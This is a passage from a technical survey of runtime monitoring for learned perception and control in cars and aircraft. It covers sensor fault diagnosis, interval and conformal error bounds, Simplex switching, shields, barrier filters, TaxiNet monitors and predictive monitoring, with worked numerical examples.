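- For every whole number *p* from 0 to *t* − 1, any group of *n* − 2*t* + *p* modules tests more than *p* modules outside the group.

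The first condition ensures that working modules outnumber faulty ones. Three modules can therefore identify at most one fault. Suppose a camera, a lidar and a radar each have their own detector, and the monitor compares every pair to see whether they agree about a pedestrian ahead:

| What is wrong | Camera and lidar | Camera and radar | Lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Agree | Agree | Agree |
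| Camera misses the pedestrian | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Lidar misses the pedestrian | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Radar misses the pedestrian | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| Camera and lidar miss the pedestrian | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| All three miss the pedestrian | Agree | Agree | Agree |

Each single fault produces a unique row of results. If the camera and lidar both miss the pedestrian, the results are the same as for a fault in the radar alone, so a monitor that assumes a single fault wrongly identifies the radar as faulty. If all three sensors miss the pedestrian, the monitor reports nothing.

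Adding modules lets a system identify more faults only if the right modules test each other. Antonante and colleagues analyse a system of 11 modules that estimates a car's position. The first condition would allow it to identify up to five faults, but it can identify only one. The third condition fails for two faults because one group of eight modules tests only one module outside the group.

Comparing outputs over time can raise the number of faults the monitor can identify. For three of the modules, which run 100 times a second, the monitor can identify one fault at any single moment, and three if it also compares their outputs across three consecutive moments. But the graph then contains each module three times, so a module that is wrong at all three moments counts as three faults. If a second module is also wrong at all three, the total is six, which exceeds the limit. Comparisons over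 time are therefore good at identifying brief errors but add much less when two detectors keep missing the same pedestrian.

The guarantee also depends on how reliable the tests are. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* applies a later version of the theory to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, with 18 tests that compare the obstacles found by the camera, lidar, radar and the module that combines them. If a test fails whenever one of the outputs it compares is wrong, the monitor can identify up to five simultaneous faults. The number drops to three if a test may also pass when all the outputs it compares are wrong, and to zero if it may pass whenever any of them is wrong. Two detectors trained on similar data may well make the same mistake, so an engineer cannot simply assume that a test will fail whenever an output is wrong.

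In a driving simulator, most of the monitors in the study caught over 80 per cent of the moments with a fault, and over 90 per cent of their alarms were justified. The recordings came from ten staged scenarios, so these figures do not predict false-alarm rates in ordinary traffic. In another scenario, a deer crossed the road, and the radar detected it but the camera did not. The monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision, and the car needed 1.4 seconds to stop. The alarm stopped when the deer left the radar's field of view, because the camera and lidar both missed the deer and their outputs therefore agreed. It resumed when the radar detected the deer again.

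A temporal property could have kept the alarm on. The study suggests a test that assumes an obstacle probably has not disappeared just because it has left a sensor's field of view. A formula for this would count an object last detected at the edge of the radar's view as present until the area is visible again and empty.

### Intervals instead of exact values

When the detector does find an object, the monitor must still account for how much an error in the object's position can change the verdict. *Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions* (2023) represents each signal value as an interval that contains the true value. The monitor applies the usual robustness rules to the lower and upper ends of these intervals, much as Deshmukh and colleagues do for future values.

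For the four recorded gaps and the requirement that the gap stay above 5 metres, the robustness was 0.5. If each estimate may be wrong by up to 0.8 metres, the margins become:

| Time (s) | Estimated gap (m) | Lowest margin (m) | Highest margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 1.0 | 5.5 | −0.3 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 | 6.1 | 0.3 | 1.9 |

"Always" takes the minimum of each column, so the robustness lies between −0.3 and 1.3 and the verdict is undecided. Waiting does not help because the window has already closed, but another measurement can. If a lidar measures the third gap as 5.9 metres with an error of at most 0.3 metres, the true gap lies between 5.6 and 6.2 metres. The robustness of the whole property then lies between 0.3 and 1.2, so the verdict is "satisfied".

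Without a second sensor, the engineer has to choose how the car responds to an undecided verdict. If the car treats it as a violation, it in effect requires an estimated gap of more than 5.8 metres and will sometimes brake unnecessarily. If the car ignores it, a real gap of 4.7 metres may go unnoticed.

When a predicate combines several signals, the monitor must also combine their intervals. Suppose the gap must exceed the distance the car covers in two seconds, so the margin is the gap minus twice the speed. With a gap of 35 ± 0.8 metres and a speed of 16 ± 0.5 m/s, the margin lies between 34.2 − 33 = 1.2 and 35.8 − 31 = 4.8 metres. A function that turns input intervals into an interval containing every possible result is called an inclusion function. *Online Monitoring of Spatio-Temporal Properties for Imprecise Signals* (2021) extends monitoring with uncertain values to networks of locations.

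### Where the error bounds come from

Interval STL assumes the error bound of 0.8 metres, but a camera-based detector, unlike a speed sensor, has no known maximum error. Probabilistic methods instead use an error bound that holds with a stated probability.

*pacSTL* (2025) uses data about the system's behavior to compute a region that contains the system's possible states with a stated probability. The monitor derives intervals from this region and evaluates the formula with Interval STL. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) starts from camera images and uses conformal prediction, which bounds a trained network's prediction error based on its errors on held-out examples. An engineer can compute one error bound for a whole family of formulas or a bound for a single formula. The single-formula bound is at least as tight,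 but the engineer must recalculate it whenever the formula changes.

Another option is to put the probability into the predicate, as in "the gap exceeds 5 metres with a probability of at least 90 per cent". This requires the distribution of the errors, not just a bound on them. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres, so that about 95 per cent of them are smaller than 0.8 metres. If the estimated gap is 5.5 metres, the true gap exceeds 5 metres with a probability of about 89 per cent, and the predicate is false. It would be true if the required probability were 85 per cent. The verdict also depends on the assumed curve, and a bell curve does not fit the errors of a detector that is usually accurate but occasionally wrong by 10 metres.

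A high probability in every frame also does not guarantee a high probability for the whole property. At 30 frames a second, a 1.5-second window contains 45 frames. If the gap has a 99 per cent probability of being sufficient in each frame, its probability of being sufficient in all 45 is about 64 per cent when the errors are independent, but 99 per cent when the same error affects every frame. A monitor that reports one probability for the property therefore needs a model of how errors persist over time, or a bound on the largest error in the window.

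All these bounds depend on the data used to derive them. If engineers measured the detector's errors only by day, an error of 0.8 metres may be common at night, and the monitor would report "satisfied" too often. The monitor could use a wider interval when an unfamiliarity score is high, but the score would have to rise in the conditions where the detector gets worse, and Zimmermann and colleagues' results give little reason to rely on that.

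A disagreement between sensors is easier to use. If the required gap is 5 metres, the camera's nearest detected object is 9 metres away and the radar detects another at 4.5 metres, the monitor can let the gap range from 4.5 to 9 metres. The margin then lies between −0.5 and 4 metres, and the verdict changes from satisfied to undecided. If the radar also misses the nearer object, the interval stays close to 9 metres and the monitor still reports that the gap is sufficient.

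## Switching away from a learned controller after an alarm, 2018 to 2026

When a monitor raises an alarm, the car needs a safer alternative to following its learned controller, and enough time to carry it out. The usual design for this is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. It has an unverified controller that performs well, a simpler, verified fallback controller, and a switch that selects between them. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

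Sha (2008) explains the principle with a sorting program. An unverified program sorts a list, and a checker tests the result. If the result is wrong, BubbleSort, which is slow but proven correct, sorts the list instead. The final output is always correct, even if a person did the first sorting by hand.

The switch to the fallback controller has to happen while the fallback can still prevent an accident, because a car, unlike a sorting program, cannot start over after a bad command.

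### The recoverable set

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the states in which this is possible. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows state s after action a, and let β(s) be the fallback's action in s. The recoverable set R is the largest set of states with two properties:

- R contains no unsafe state.
- If s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is in R too.

Once the fallback takes over inside R, the system stays in R. Therefore, if the learned controller proposes an action a for which f(s, a) lies outside R, the switch must reject it and hand control to the fallback.

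Suppose the car approaches a stationary obstacle and the fallback simply brakes at 6 m/s². From a speed of v it needs v²/12 metres to stop, so a state is recoverable if the gap is larger than that. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), the stopping distance is 18.75 metres. The switch has to act a little earlier, because the learned controller's next command takes effect before the fallback can respond. With a time step of 0.1 seconds and a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s², the required gap depends on what the switch takes into account:

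| What may happen before the fallback brakes | Distance covered (m) | Speed afterwards (m/s) | Gap needed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 15.0 | 18.75 |
| One step of the proposed action, braking at 2 m/s² | 1.49 | 14.8 | 19.7 |
| One step of any possible action | 1.52 | 15.3 | 21.0 |
| Two steps of any possible actions | 3.06 | 15.6 | 23.3 |

The second row gives the least cautious usable rule, but the switch must receive the proposed action and predict its effect. The rules in the last two rows treat the learned controller as a black box and assume worst-case behavior.

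Moving obstacles require more computation. While the car is driving, the method in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) computes the regions that the car and other vehicles could reach. It switches to the safety controller if the car's region overlaps with an obstacle or another vehicle's region.

### The distance an alarm uses up

These gaps assume that the switch acts on the current state. If it depends on an alarm that needs three frames at 10 frames a second, the car travels another 4.5 metres in the extra 0.3 seconds. The total stopping distance is then 23.25 metres, before any delay in the brakes. If the engineer overlooks the alarm delay and the problem first becomes visible 18.75 metres from the obstacle, the car starts braking at 14.25 metres and hits the obstacle at about 26 km/h.

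Properties with longer deadlines delay the alarm much more. If a monitor checks "the brake comes on within 2 seconds" by waiting for the full deadline, the car travels 30 metres before the monitor reports a violation. Such a property is useful for finding faults in recordings, but switching controllers requires a condition that can be evaluated at once, or a monitor that predicts the violation.

The fallback also has to start on time. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework for robots, makes this part of the switching rule. The switch runs once every Δ seconds, and the fallback must run at least as often. The switch hands control to the fallback if any possible sequence of actions could take the system out of its safe set within 2Δ. Otherwise, the system is certain to remain safe until the next check and for another Δ after that, which gives the fallback time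 to run at least once. Desai and colleagues prove that the system then always stays in the safe set.

Desai and colleagues tested the framework on a drone that patrolled a simulated city for 104 hours. The fallback prevented 109 potential failures, but the drone still crashed 34 times. In every crash, the switch had acted, but the computer had not run the fallback soon enough. These delays violated the proof's timing assumption, so the proof still holds. They expect a real-time operating system to prevent such crashes. They also ran the software on a real drone.

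### Returning control to the learned controller

In the original architecture, the fallback stayed in charge until someone re-enabled the controller it had replaced. This is reasonable for a rare software fault, but a learned controller may make one bad decision and then perform well for an hour. Phan and colleagues and Desai and colleagues therefore add a rule for switching back. Its condition has to be stricter than the negation of the condition for switching to the fallback, or control would pass back and forth at the boundary.

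Phan and colleagues simulated a small rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s that can brake at 1.6 m/s². When the rover is at top speed, the fallback controller takes over if the next step would leave less than 0.41 metres to the nearest obstacle. That distance includes 0.2 metres for braking, 0.2 metres of clearance and 0.01 metres for what the sensors may miss between their beams. The learned controller gets control back only when the distance is at least 0.81 metres, which adds the 0.4 metres the rover can cover in five time steps.

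While the fallback drives, Neural Simplex continues to train the network, heavily penalizing actions that would leave the recoverable set. The rover started from 10,000 random positions, and the fallback took over in 456 of these runs. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without its fallback on 1,000 starts. The additional training raised the number of runs that reached the target from 865 to 970. It cut the number in which the network proposed an unrecoverable action from 100 to 8, which is still too many to remove the fallback.

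Switching reduces performance somewhat. In Desai and colleagues' test, the drone completed a course in 10 seconds with only the unverified controller, 14 seconds with both controllers, and 24 seconds with only the fallback. Using only the unverified controller could cause collisions. During the 104 hours, the unverified controllers were in control more than 96 per cent of the time.

A stable handover is a separate problem. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), control can return to the high-performance controller only when the system is both safe and stable. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) implements Simplex around learned components in two systems and notes that engineers have to design the switching rule for each system separately.

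The fallback can be hard to verify. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace the advance proof of the fallback's safety with checks at runtime, so the fallback can also be a neural network. In one of their case studies, the architecture provably prevents collisions within groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the neural controllers occasionally issue unsafe commands.

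### Correcting single actions

Simplex temporarily replaces the whole controller, whereas a shield replaces only the actions that would violate a specification. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, generate shields automatically from temporal-logic formulas.

The first step turns the formula into a safety automaton, a finite-state machine that tracks the system's behavior and has some states marked as safe. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines the automaton so that a run that leaves the safe states can never return to them. The second step combines the automaton with a simplified model of the environment and works backwards, removing states from which no available action is certain to lead to a remaining state, until there are no more to remove. The shield then allows only actions that lead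 to the remaining states.

Suppose the road is divided into cells and the car moves 3 cells per step. Braking reduces its speed by 1 cell per step, starting with the step in which it is applied, so the car covers 2 cells and then 1 before stopping. It must therefore start braking at least 4 cells from the obstacle to avoid reaching it. If the car is 6 cells away and keeps its speed, it will not collide in the next step, but it will then be 3 cells away at full speed, too close to stop in time. The shield therefore blocks this action and makes the car brake.

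Alshiekh and colleagues say the method's main drawback is that it needs a model of when an action is unsafe. Phan and colleagues add that the method targets systems with finitely many states and actions, so engineers must first divide continuous speeds and distances into cells.

Alshiekh and colleagues report that shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones, and that shielding usually improved learning. Phan and colleagues, however, trained controllers for an inverted pendulum by replacing their unrecoverable actions with safe ones. When tested without this protection, the controllers proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 runs, while controllers trained with penalties for such actions did so in none. The two findings are compatible. A network that never experiences the consequences of a bad action does not learn to avoid it, so a shield used in training has to stay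 in place afterwards.

A barrier-function filter also corrects single actions, but changes them as little as possible. The engineer chooses a function h that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary, and requires that h not fall too quickly:

dh/dt ≥ −α · h

The constant α determines how fast the system may approach the boundary. At the boundary, h may not decrease. The filter selects the permitted action closest to the network's output.

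For the car, h can be the gap minus the braking distance, d − v²/12. With acceleration a, the rate of change of h is −v − va/6, so the condition becomes

a ≤ 6 · (αh/v − 1).

At 15 m/s with a gap of 30 metres, h is 11.25 metres. If α is 1 per second, the acceleration may be at most −1.5 m/s². If the network outputs only 0.5 m/s² of braking, the filter increases it to 1.5 m/s². At 40 metres the limit is +2.5 m/s², so the filter leaves the same output unchanged, and at 18.75 metres it requires the full 6 m/s² of braking. A Simplex switch would not intervene at 30 metres and would later brake at full force.

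*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) derives the switching condition from a barrier function and applies it to a neural controller for a small power grid. In the experiments, the system switched away from the neural controller only shortly before a safety violation would have become unavoidable.

The methods need different models:

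| Method | Response to an unsafe proposal | Model it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Simplex | The fallback takes over until conditions improve | Effect of the proposed action over one step, and the fallback's recoverable set |
| SOTER | The fallback takes over until conditions improve | Everything any controller could do within 2Δ, and a fallback proven safe |
| Shield | A safe action replaces the proposed one | Finite model of the system and its surroundings |
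| Barrier-function filter | The nearest permitted action replaces the proposed one | Equations for how actions change the state, and a suitable h |

Each of these switching methods also requires the current state. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers have full access to it, and Desai and colleagues assume trusted estimators with bounded errors. The engineer can add a known error bound to the required gap, but this does not help when the detector misses a pedestrian.

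*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) combines shielding with conformal prediction for a simulated aircraft whose position comes from a neural network. The shield can then work with a set of possible positions and allow an action only if it is safe for all of them.

### TaxiNet

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing network that guides an aircraft along a runway or taxiway. It uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the line. A simple controller then steers the aircraft towards the line. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. For a 30-second run, the STL formula is G[0,30] (|offset| ≤ 1.5). The only offset available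 from the camera is TaxiNet's own estimate, so researchers have built several monitors that use other evidence.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, extracted rules from the network's internal activations that indicate an error of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image matches such a rule, the system discards it and takes another. After ten rejected images in a row, it aborts. Of 11,108 test images, 9,125 passed. To analyse the results, Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the offset into five classes and the heading into three:

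| | All images | Images that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct offset class | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Correct heading class | 70.0% | 76.0% |

The improvement is modest. Based on the reported counts, the check rejected about a third of the images with a wrong heading class (1,143 of 3,333). It also rejected 840 images with the right class, though some of these may have had a wrong offset.

They then replaced the camera and network with a table of error probabilities and used a model checker to compute how likely the aircraft was to leave the taxiway (an offset of more than 8 metres) or to turn by more than 35 degrees. The check made both less likely, and the probability of aborting was very small. That low probability depends on the model's assumption that each new image fails independently with a probability of 17.9 per cent, which gives ten failures in a row a probability of about 3 in 100 million.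 Ten images of the same patch of taxiway taken moments apart are likely to fail together, so aborts could be far more common.

A small error by the network may be harmless in the middle of the runway and dangerous at the edge. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, therefore trained a monitor to recognise images that lead to an accident. They proceeded in four steps:

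1. They divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into a grid of about a million states, rendered the camera image for each in a flight simulator, and recorded TaxiNet's steering command.
2. From these commands they computed every state from which TaxiNet would steer the aircraft off the runway within 8 seconds, at a constant speed of 5 m/s.
3. They repeated this for three runways, at 9 a.m. and 9 p.m., with clear and overcast skies, then labelled 20,000 random images from each of the 12 combinations as safe or unsafe.
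4. They trained an image classifier on the resulting 240,000 images.

During a run, the classifier needs only the current image. If it reports an unsafe one, a fallback takes over. Gupta and colleagues tested it at 5 p.m., a time absent from the training data. Recall is the share of unsafe images that it flagged:

| Airport | In training? | Recall, clear / overcast (%) | Accuracy, clear / overcast (%) |
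|---|---|---|---|
| Moses Lake | Yes | 91.5 / 92.2 | 95.9 / 97.0 |
| Atlanta | Yes | 97.4 / 95.9 | 98.2 / 98.0 |
| Eielson | Yes | 93.2 / 93.7 | 97.7 / 98.0 |
| Newark | No | 96.3 / 94.2 | 96.3 / 96.7 |
| San Francisco | No | 90.3 / 90.6 | 89.7 / 90.6 |

The classifier flagged images taken near the runway's edge by day but accepted similar ones at night, when the runway lights helped TaxiNet estimate the aircraft's position. Gupta and colleagues report that it worked better than monitors based on prediction errors or on disagreement between several networks.

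At San Francisco, however, the classifier missed nearly one unsafe image in ten. In clear weather there, it also flagged more than 10 per cent of the safe images. This follows from the accuracy and recall in the table. Accuracy is a weighted average of recall (the share of unsafe images classified correctly) and the share of safe images classified correctly, so when accuracy is lower than recall, the share for safe images must be lower than accuracy.

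A Simplex guarantee requires knowing the states from which the fallback still succeeds. The labels only describe where TaxiNet fails, so even a correct alarm is not enough for the guarantee. An aircraft close to the edge and pointing outwards may be in neither set of states. Gupta and colleagues leave the design of a good fallback to future work.

*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) tests two fallback controllers. One uses the same steering formula as before but takes position and heading from GPS instead of TaxiNet. The other slows the aircraft whenever the monitor raises an alarm, which kept it on the runway in simulated runs where it left the runway under TaxiNet alone. With the monitor and fallback, the system processed 25 images a second instead of 33. At 5 m/s, the aircraft therefore travels 20 centimetres between images instead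 of 15, which is a small difference on a taxiway.

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presents a Collins Aerospace design that relies mainly on conventional instruments. One monitor uses GPS velocity to calculate the aircraft's offset, another detects the painted line with ordinary image processing, and a third uses measured accelerations when the other two are unavailable. A selector picks the most reliable estimate, and the system commands normal speed, slow or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate. A fourth monitor checks whether the image resembles the training data, which helps determine when the aircraft can resume normal speed. In a demonstration at 4 p.m., the team deliberately used a network trained only on morning images, and the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe.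 The presentation gives no failure or false-alarm rates.

A landing aircraft cannot halt, so its systems need to detect an unreliable position estimate early. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a consistency check from GPS receivers. A neural network detects features of the runway and estimates the uncertainty of each. Four runway corners, for example, provide eight image coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns. If no combination of position and orientation fits all the coordinates within their uncertainties, at least one detection must be wrong. The check would miss a consistent mistake, such as detecting four corners of the wrong runway.

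### False alarms per hour

A false-alarm rate that seems low for single images can be too high in operation. At 10 frames a second, a monitor checks 36,000 frames an hour, so a false alarm in one frame out of 10,000 means 3.6 false alarms an hour. Limiting false alarms to one in 1,000 hours requires a rate of one in 36 million frames.

At 15 m/s, the car travels another 4.5 metres while the system waits for three alarms in a row. Like the three-out-of-five rule for unfamiliar frames, this requirement helps little if the same shadow causes false alarms in neighbouring frames.

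The tolerable rate of false alarms depends on the response to an alarm. An aircraft that slows from 5 m/s loses a few seconds, but a car that brakes at 6 m/s² on a busy road may cause an accident. The rate of more than 10 per cent at San Francisco probably does not apply to an ordinary taxi run, because a normal run stays near the centreline and at least the training images came from random states. If it did apply, a monitor checking 25 images a second would raise more than two false alarms a second. Developers therefore need to measure false alarms on ordinary runs, in alarms per hour, as well as on sets of images.

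### Standards for runtime assurance

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires developers to show that a program does what its requirements specify and nothing else. Cofer points out that nothing in a network's source code can be traced to a requirement, so the usual tests cannot provide this evidence. Under ASTM F3269, the developer instead surrounds the unverified function with monitors and a safe alternative, and shows that this architecture limits what the function can do.

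The 2017 edition covered unmanned aircraft. The title of the 2021 edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), refers to aircraft systems in general. It describes runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance. Its scope extends beyond neural networks to what ASTM calls "unassured functions", and to purchased products not developed to aerospace standards. The Japanese Standards Association still lists the 2021 edition in ASTM's aviation volume for 2026. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including specialists from Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explain the reasoning for the revision.

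The commercial aim, according to Cofer, is to let a developer keep improving the network without recertifying the whole aircraft, which could be possible if the FAA accepts the monitors and the architecture. The safety case would then rest on the switch and the fallback, which change less often.

Păsăreanu and colleagues present their error probabilities as a possible step towards the quantitative evaluation that AI certification will need but still lacks. They refer to the first machine-learning guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, published in 2021. But their analysis assumes that operating conditions match those in the test images. This assumption fails when a network is trained in the morning and used in the afternoon, as in Cofer's demonstration.

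The approach also requires the monitors and the fallback to be easier to verify than the network, which Cofer lists as a potential problem. A taxiing system can plausibly meet this requirement because GPS and a painted line provide independent measurements of the same offset. A car has no comparable instrument for detecting pedestrians, so its monitor may need a second neural detector that is just as hard to verify as the first.

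## Predicting a violation before it happens, 2018 to 2026

A fallback controller can prevent an accident only if it takes over early enough, so an alarm is most useful before the violation. For an "always" requirement, the robustness intervals of Deshmukh and colleagues cannot warn before the violation, because they cover every possible continuation of a run. A predictive monitor estimates which continuations are likely and can warn seconds earlier. But this estimate usually comes from a trained network, which adds a learned component to the monitor itself.

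### A network that predicts the verdict

Many cyber-physical systems, such as a car that switches between cruising and braking, are hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete modes. Reachability tools compute whether such a system can get from its current state to an unsafe one within a given time. This problem is undecidable in general, and tools that approximate the answer are usually too slow to run during a drive.

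Neural State Classification (2018) does the slow reachability analysis in advance. Engineers sample many states, use a reachability tool to label each one as safe or unsafe, and train a network on the labels. During the drive, the network classifies the current state in a single pass. It is very accurate but sometimes wrong, so *Neural Predictive Monitoring* (Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues, 2019) added conformal prediction to estimate how reliable each classification is.

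In *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023), the monitor gives each possible label a score of 1 minus the likelihood the network assigns to it. It then compares this score with the scores of the correct labels on held-out calibration states. Suppose the network assigns the current state a likelihood of 0.9 for "safe" and 0.1 for "unsafe", so the scores are 0.1 and 0.9. If 40 of 99 calibration states have a score above 0.1 and 2 have a score above 0.9, the p-value is about 0.4 for "safe" and between 0.02 and 0.03 for "unsafe".

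The monitor keeps every label whose p-value exceeds the permitted error rate. At a 5 per cent error rate, only "safe" remains, so the monitor reports it. At 1 per cent, both labels remain, and the monitor treats the prediction as unreliable. It does the same if no label remains.

The permitted error rate applies to all states together, which is a problem when violations are rare. If 2 per cent of states lead to a violation, a monitor that misses all of them is wrong in only 2 per cent of cases. Cairoli and colleagues describe a variant that guarantees an error rate for each label separately. It needs enough unsafe calibration states, which are the hardest to collect for a well-designed car.

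The original method also assumes that the monitor knows the true current state. *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2021) extended it to incomplete and noisy measurements. One version predicts the verdict directly from recent measurements, and another reconstructs the states first. In both, the correct labels come from the true states in a simulation, so the calibration errors include the effect of the noise. The extension covers only deterministic systems, whose current state determines their future, which excludes settings such as a street with pedestrians.

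### From calibration runs to an error bound

Conformal prediction also works for predictors that output a number. The common version, split conformal prediction, divides the recorded runs into a training set and a calibration set and proceeds as follows:

1. Train the predictor on the training runs.
2. Apply it to each calibration run and compute an error score, where a higher score means a worse error.
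3. Sort the K calibration scores and take the *p*-th smallest, where *p* is (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, and δ is the permitted error rate.
4. Use this value, C, as a bound on the score of the next run.

With 99 calibration runs and a permitted error rate of 5 per cent, *p* is 95. This choice relies only on exchangeability, which means that every order of the 100 runs (the 99 and the new one) is equally likely. The new run's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the 95th smallest calibration score only if it is among the five highest of the 100, which has a probability of at most 5 per cent.

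This argument does not depend on the quality of the predictor or the distribution of its errors. A poor predictor produces a large C. With fewer than 19 calibration runs, *p* exceeds K and there is no finite bound.

Runs recorded independently under the same conditions are exchangeable, but consecutive frames of one drive are not, because each depends on the one before. An hour of video from a single drive therefore cannot replace 99 separate drives.

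The 95 per cent is an average over calibration sets as well as over new runs. An engineer who happens to collect 99 easy runs gets a C that is too small. For a fixed set of 99 runs, the actual coverage typically differs from 95 per cent by about 2 percentage points. With several thousand runs, the difference shrinks to a fraction of a point.

Coverage is also an average over situations, and collecting more runs does not change that. Suppose the bound fails on 3 per cent of daytime drives and 23 per cent of night drives. With nine daytime drives for every night drive, the average failure rate is 5 per cent, so a 95 per cent guarantee holds even though the monitor is unreliable at night.

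A test in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* shows that a monitor with good average results can still miss many violations. On recordings from Waymo, the monitor met its target coverage of 90 per cent. For one safety-critical property, which held 96 per cent of the time, 98.5 per cent of its "safe" verdicts were correct, but it also reported "safe" at 31.9 per cent of the moments when the property was violated.

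### Bounding the robustness directly

In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023) train a network to predict the system's future states instead of a verdict, so the same network can be used with many STL formulas. The monitor appends the predicted states to the observed ones and computes the robustness of the combined trajectory.

Their direct method uses the error in this robustness as its score:

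R = predicted robustness − actual robustness

A positive score means that the prediction was too optimistic. Conformal prediction yields a C that R exceeds with a probability of at most δ. Rearranging R ≤ C gives

actual robustness ≥ predicted robustness − C,

which therefore holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

For example, a monitor might check the property "the gap stays above 5 metres for the next 3 seconds" using 99 calibration runs and a permitted error rate of 5 per cent. If the 95th smallest score is 1.4 metres and the predicted robustness is 2.1 metres, the lower bound is 0.7 metres. Because the bound is positive, the monitor can certify the property in advance. If the predicted robustness is 1.1 metres, the bound is −0.3 metres and the monitor cannot certify the property, even though the predicted run satisfies it. A negative bound means only that the monitor cannot rule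 out a violation. To predict a violation with 95 per cent confidence, the engineer has to calibrate a second bound for the negated formula.

Lindemann and colleagues note that their probabilities are unconditional, so a 95 per cent guarantee covers all runs, including those the monitor does not certify. It does not mean that a certified run is safe with a probability of 95 per cent. On average, at most 5 runs in 100 are both certified and in violation. If the monitor certifies 80 of the 100, up to 5 of those 80 may violate the property, and if it certifies only 10, up to half of them may.

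### Bounding the states first

The indirect method bounds the error in the predicted state at every future moment, then computes the lowest robustness that any states within those bounds could produce. All the bounds must hold at once, so the method divides the permitted probability of error equally among the moments. If 5 per cent is permitted over three future moments, each gets about 1.7 per cent. With 99 calibration runs, *p* is then 99, so the bound at each moment is the largest prediction error at that moment in any of the runs.

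In the same example, the calculation could look like this:

| Seconds ahead | Predicted gap (m) | Margin over 5 m | Error bound (m) | Worst margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.2 |

The lower bound is the smallest value in the last column, 0.2 metres, compared with 0.7 metres for the direct method. The indirect method is more conservative because it allows for the worst error at every moment and in either direction, while the direct score measures only the error in the final robustness. However, the indirect method also shows when a problem would arise. If the last margin in the table were negative, the planner would know that the problem was 3 seconds ahead.

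The indirect method also needs far more data. With 99 calibration runs and a permitted error of 5 per cent, its bounds are finite for at most five future moments. Covering 200 moments takes at least 3,999 runs.

### Results for an aircraft and a car

Lindemann and colleagues first tested both methods on a simulated F-16 fighter manoeuvring to avoid hitting the ground. The property required the altitude to stay at or above 750 metres for the next 200 time steps, or 2 seconds. They trained the predictor on 1,520 runs, calibrated it on 5,680 and tested it on 100, with a permitted error rate of 5 per cent.

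The direct bound held in 96 of the 100 test runs. With both methods, every run that the monitor certified did satisfy the property. The indirect method gave lower robustness estimates, as expected. Dividing 5 per cent among 200 moments makes *p* equal to 5,680, so each state bound was the largest error in the calibration set, even with this many calibration runs.

The second test used a driving simulator and two learned controllers that keep a car in its lane through a long left turn. One property required the car to stay within 2.25 of the lane's centre after the first 10 seconds. The other required that whenever the car was 1.25 or more off centre, a 5-second period within 1.25 of the centre start within the next 5 seconds. Each controller had only 200 calibration runs. This was enough for the direct method but not for the indirect one, which could have covered at most ten future moments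 with that many runs.

| Controller | Property | Runs in which the bound held (of 100) | Runs without a false certificate (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates an expert | Stay near the centre | 95 | 99 |
| Imitates an expert | Return to the centre | 98 | 99 |
| Learned barrier function | Stay near the centre | 95 | 100 |
| Learned barrier function | Return to the centre | 92 | 98 |

The 92 is consistent with the guarantee, because a deviation of 3 from the expected 95 is unremarkable with 100 test runs and 200 calibration runs. The last column is harder to interpret because it counts uncertified runs as runs without a false certificate, so a monitor that never certified anything would score 100.

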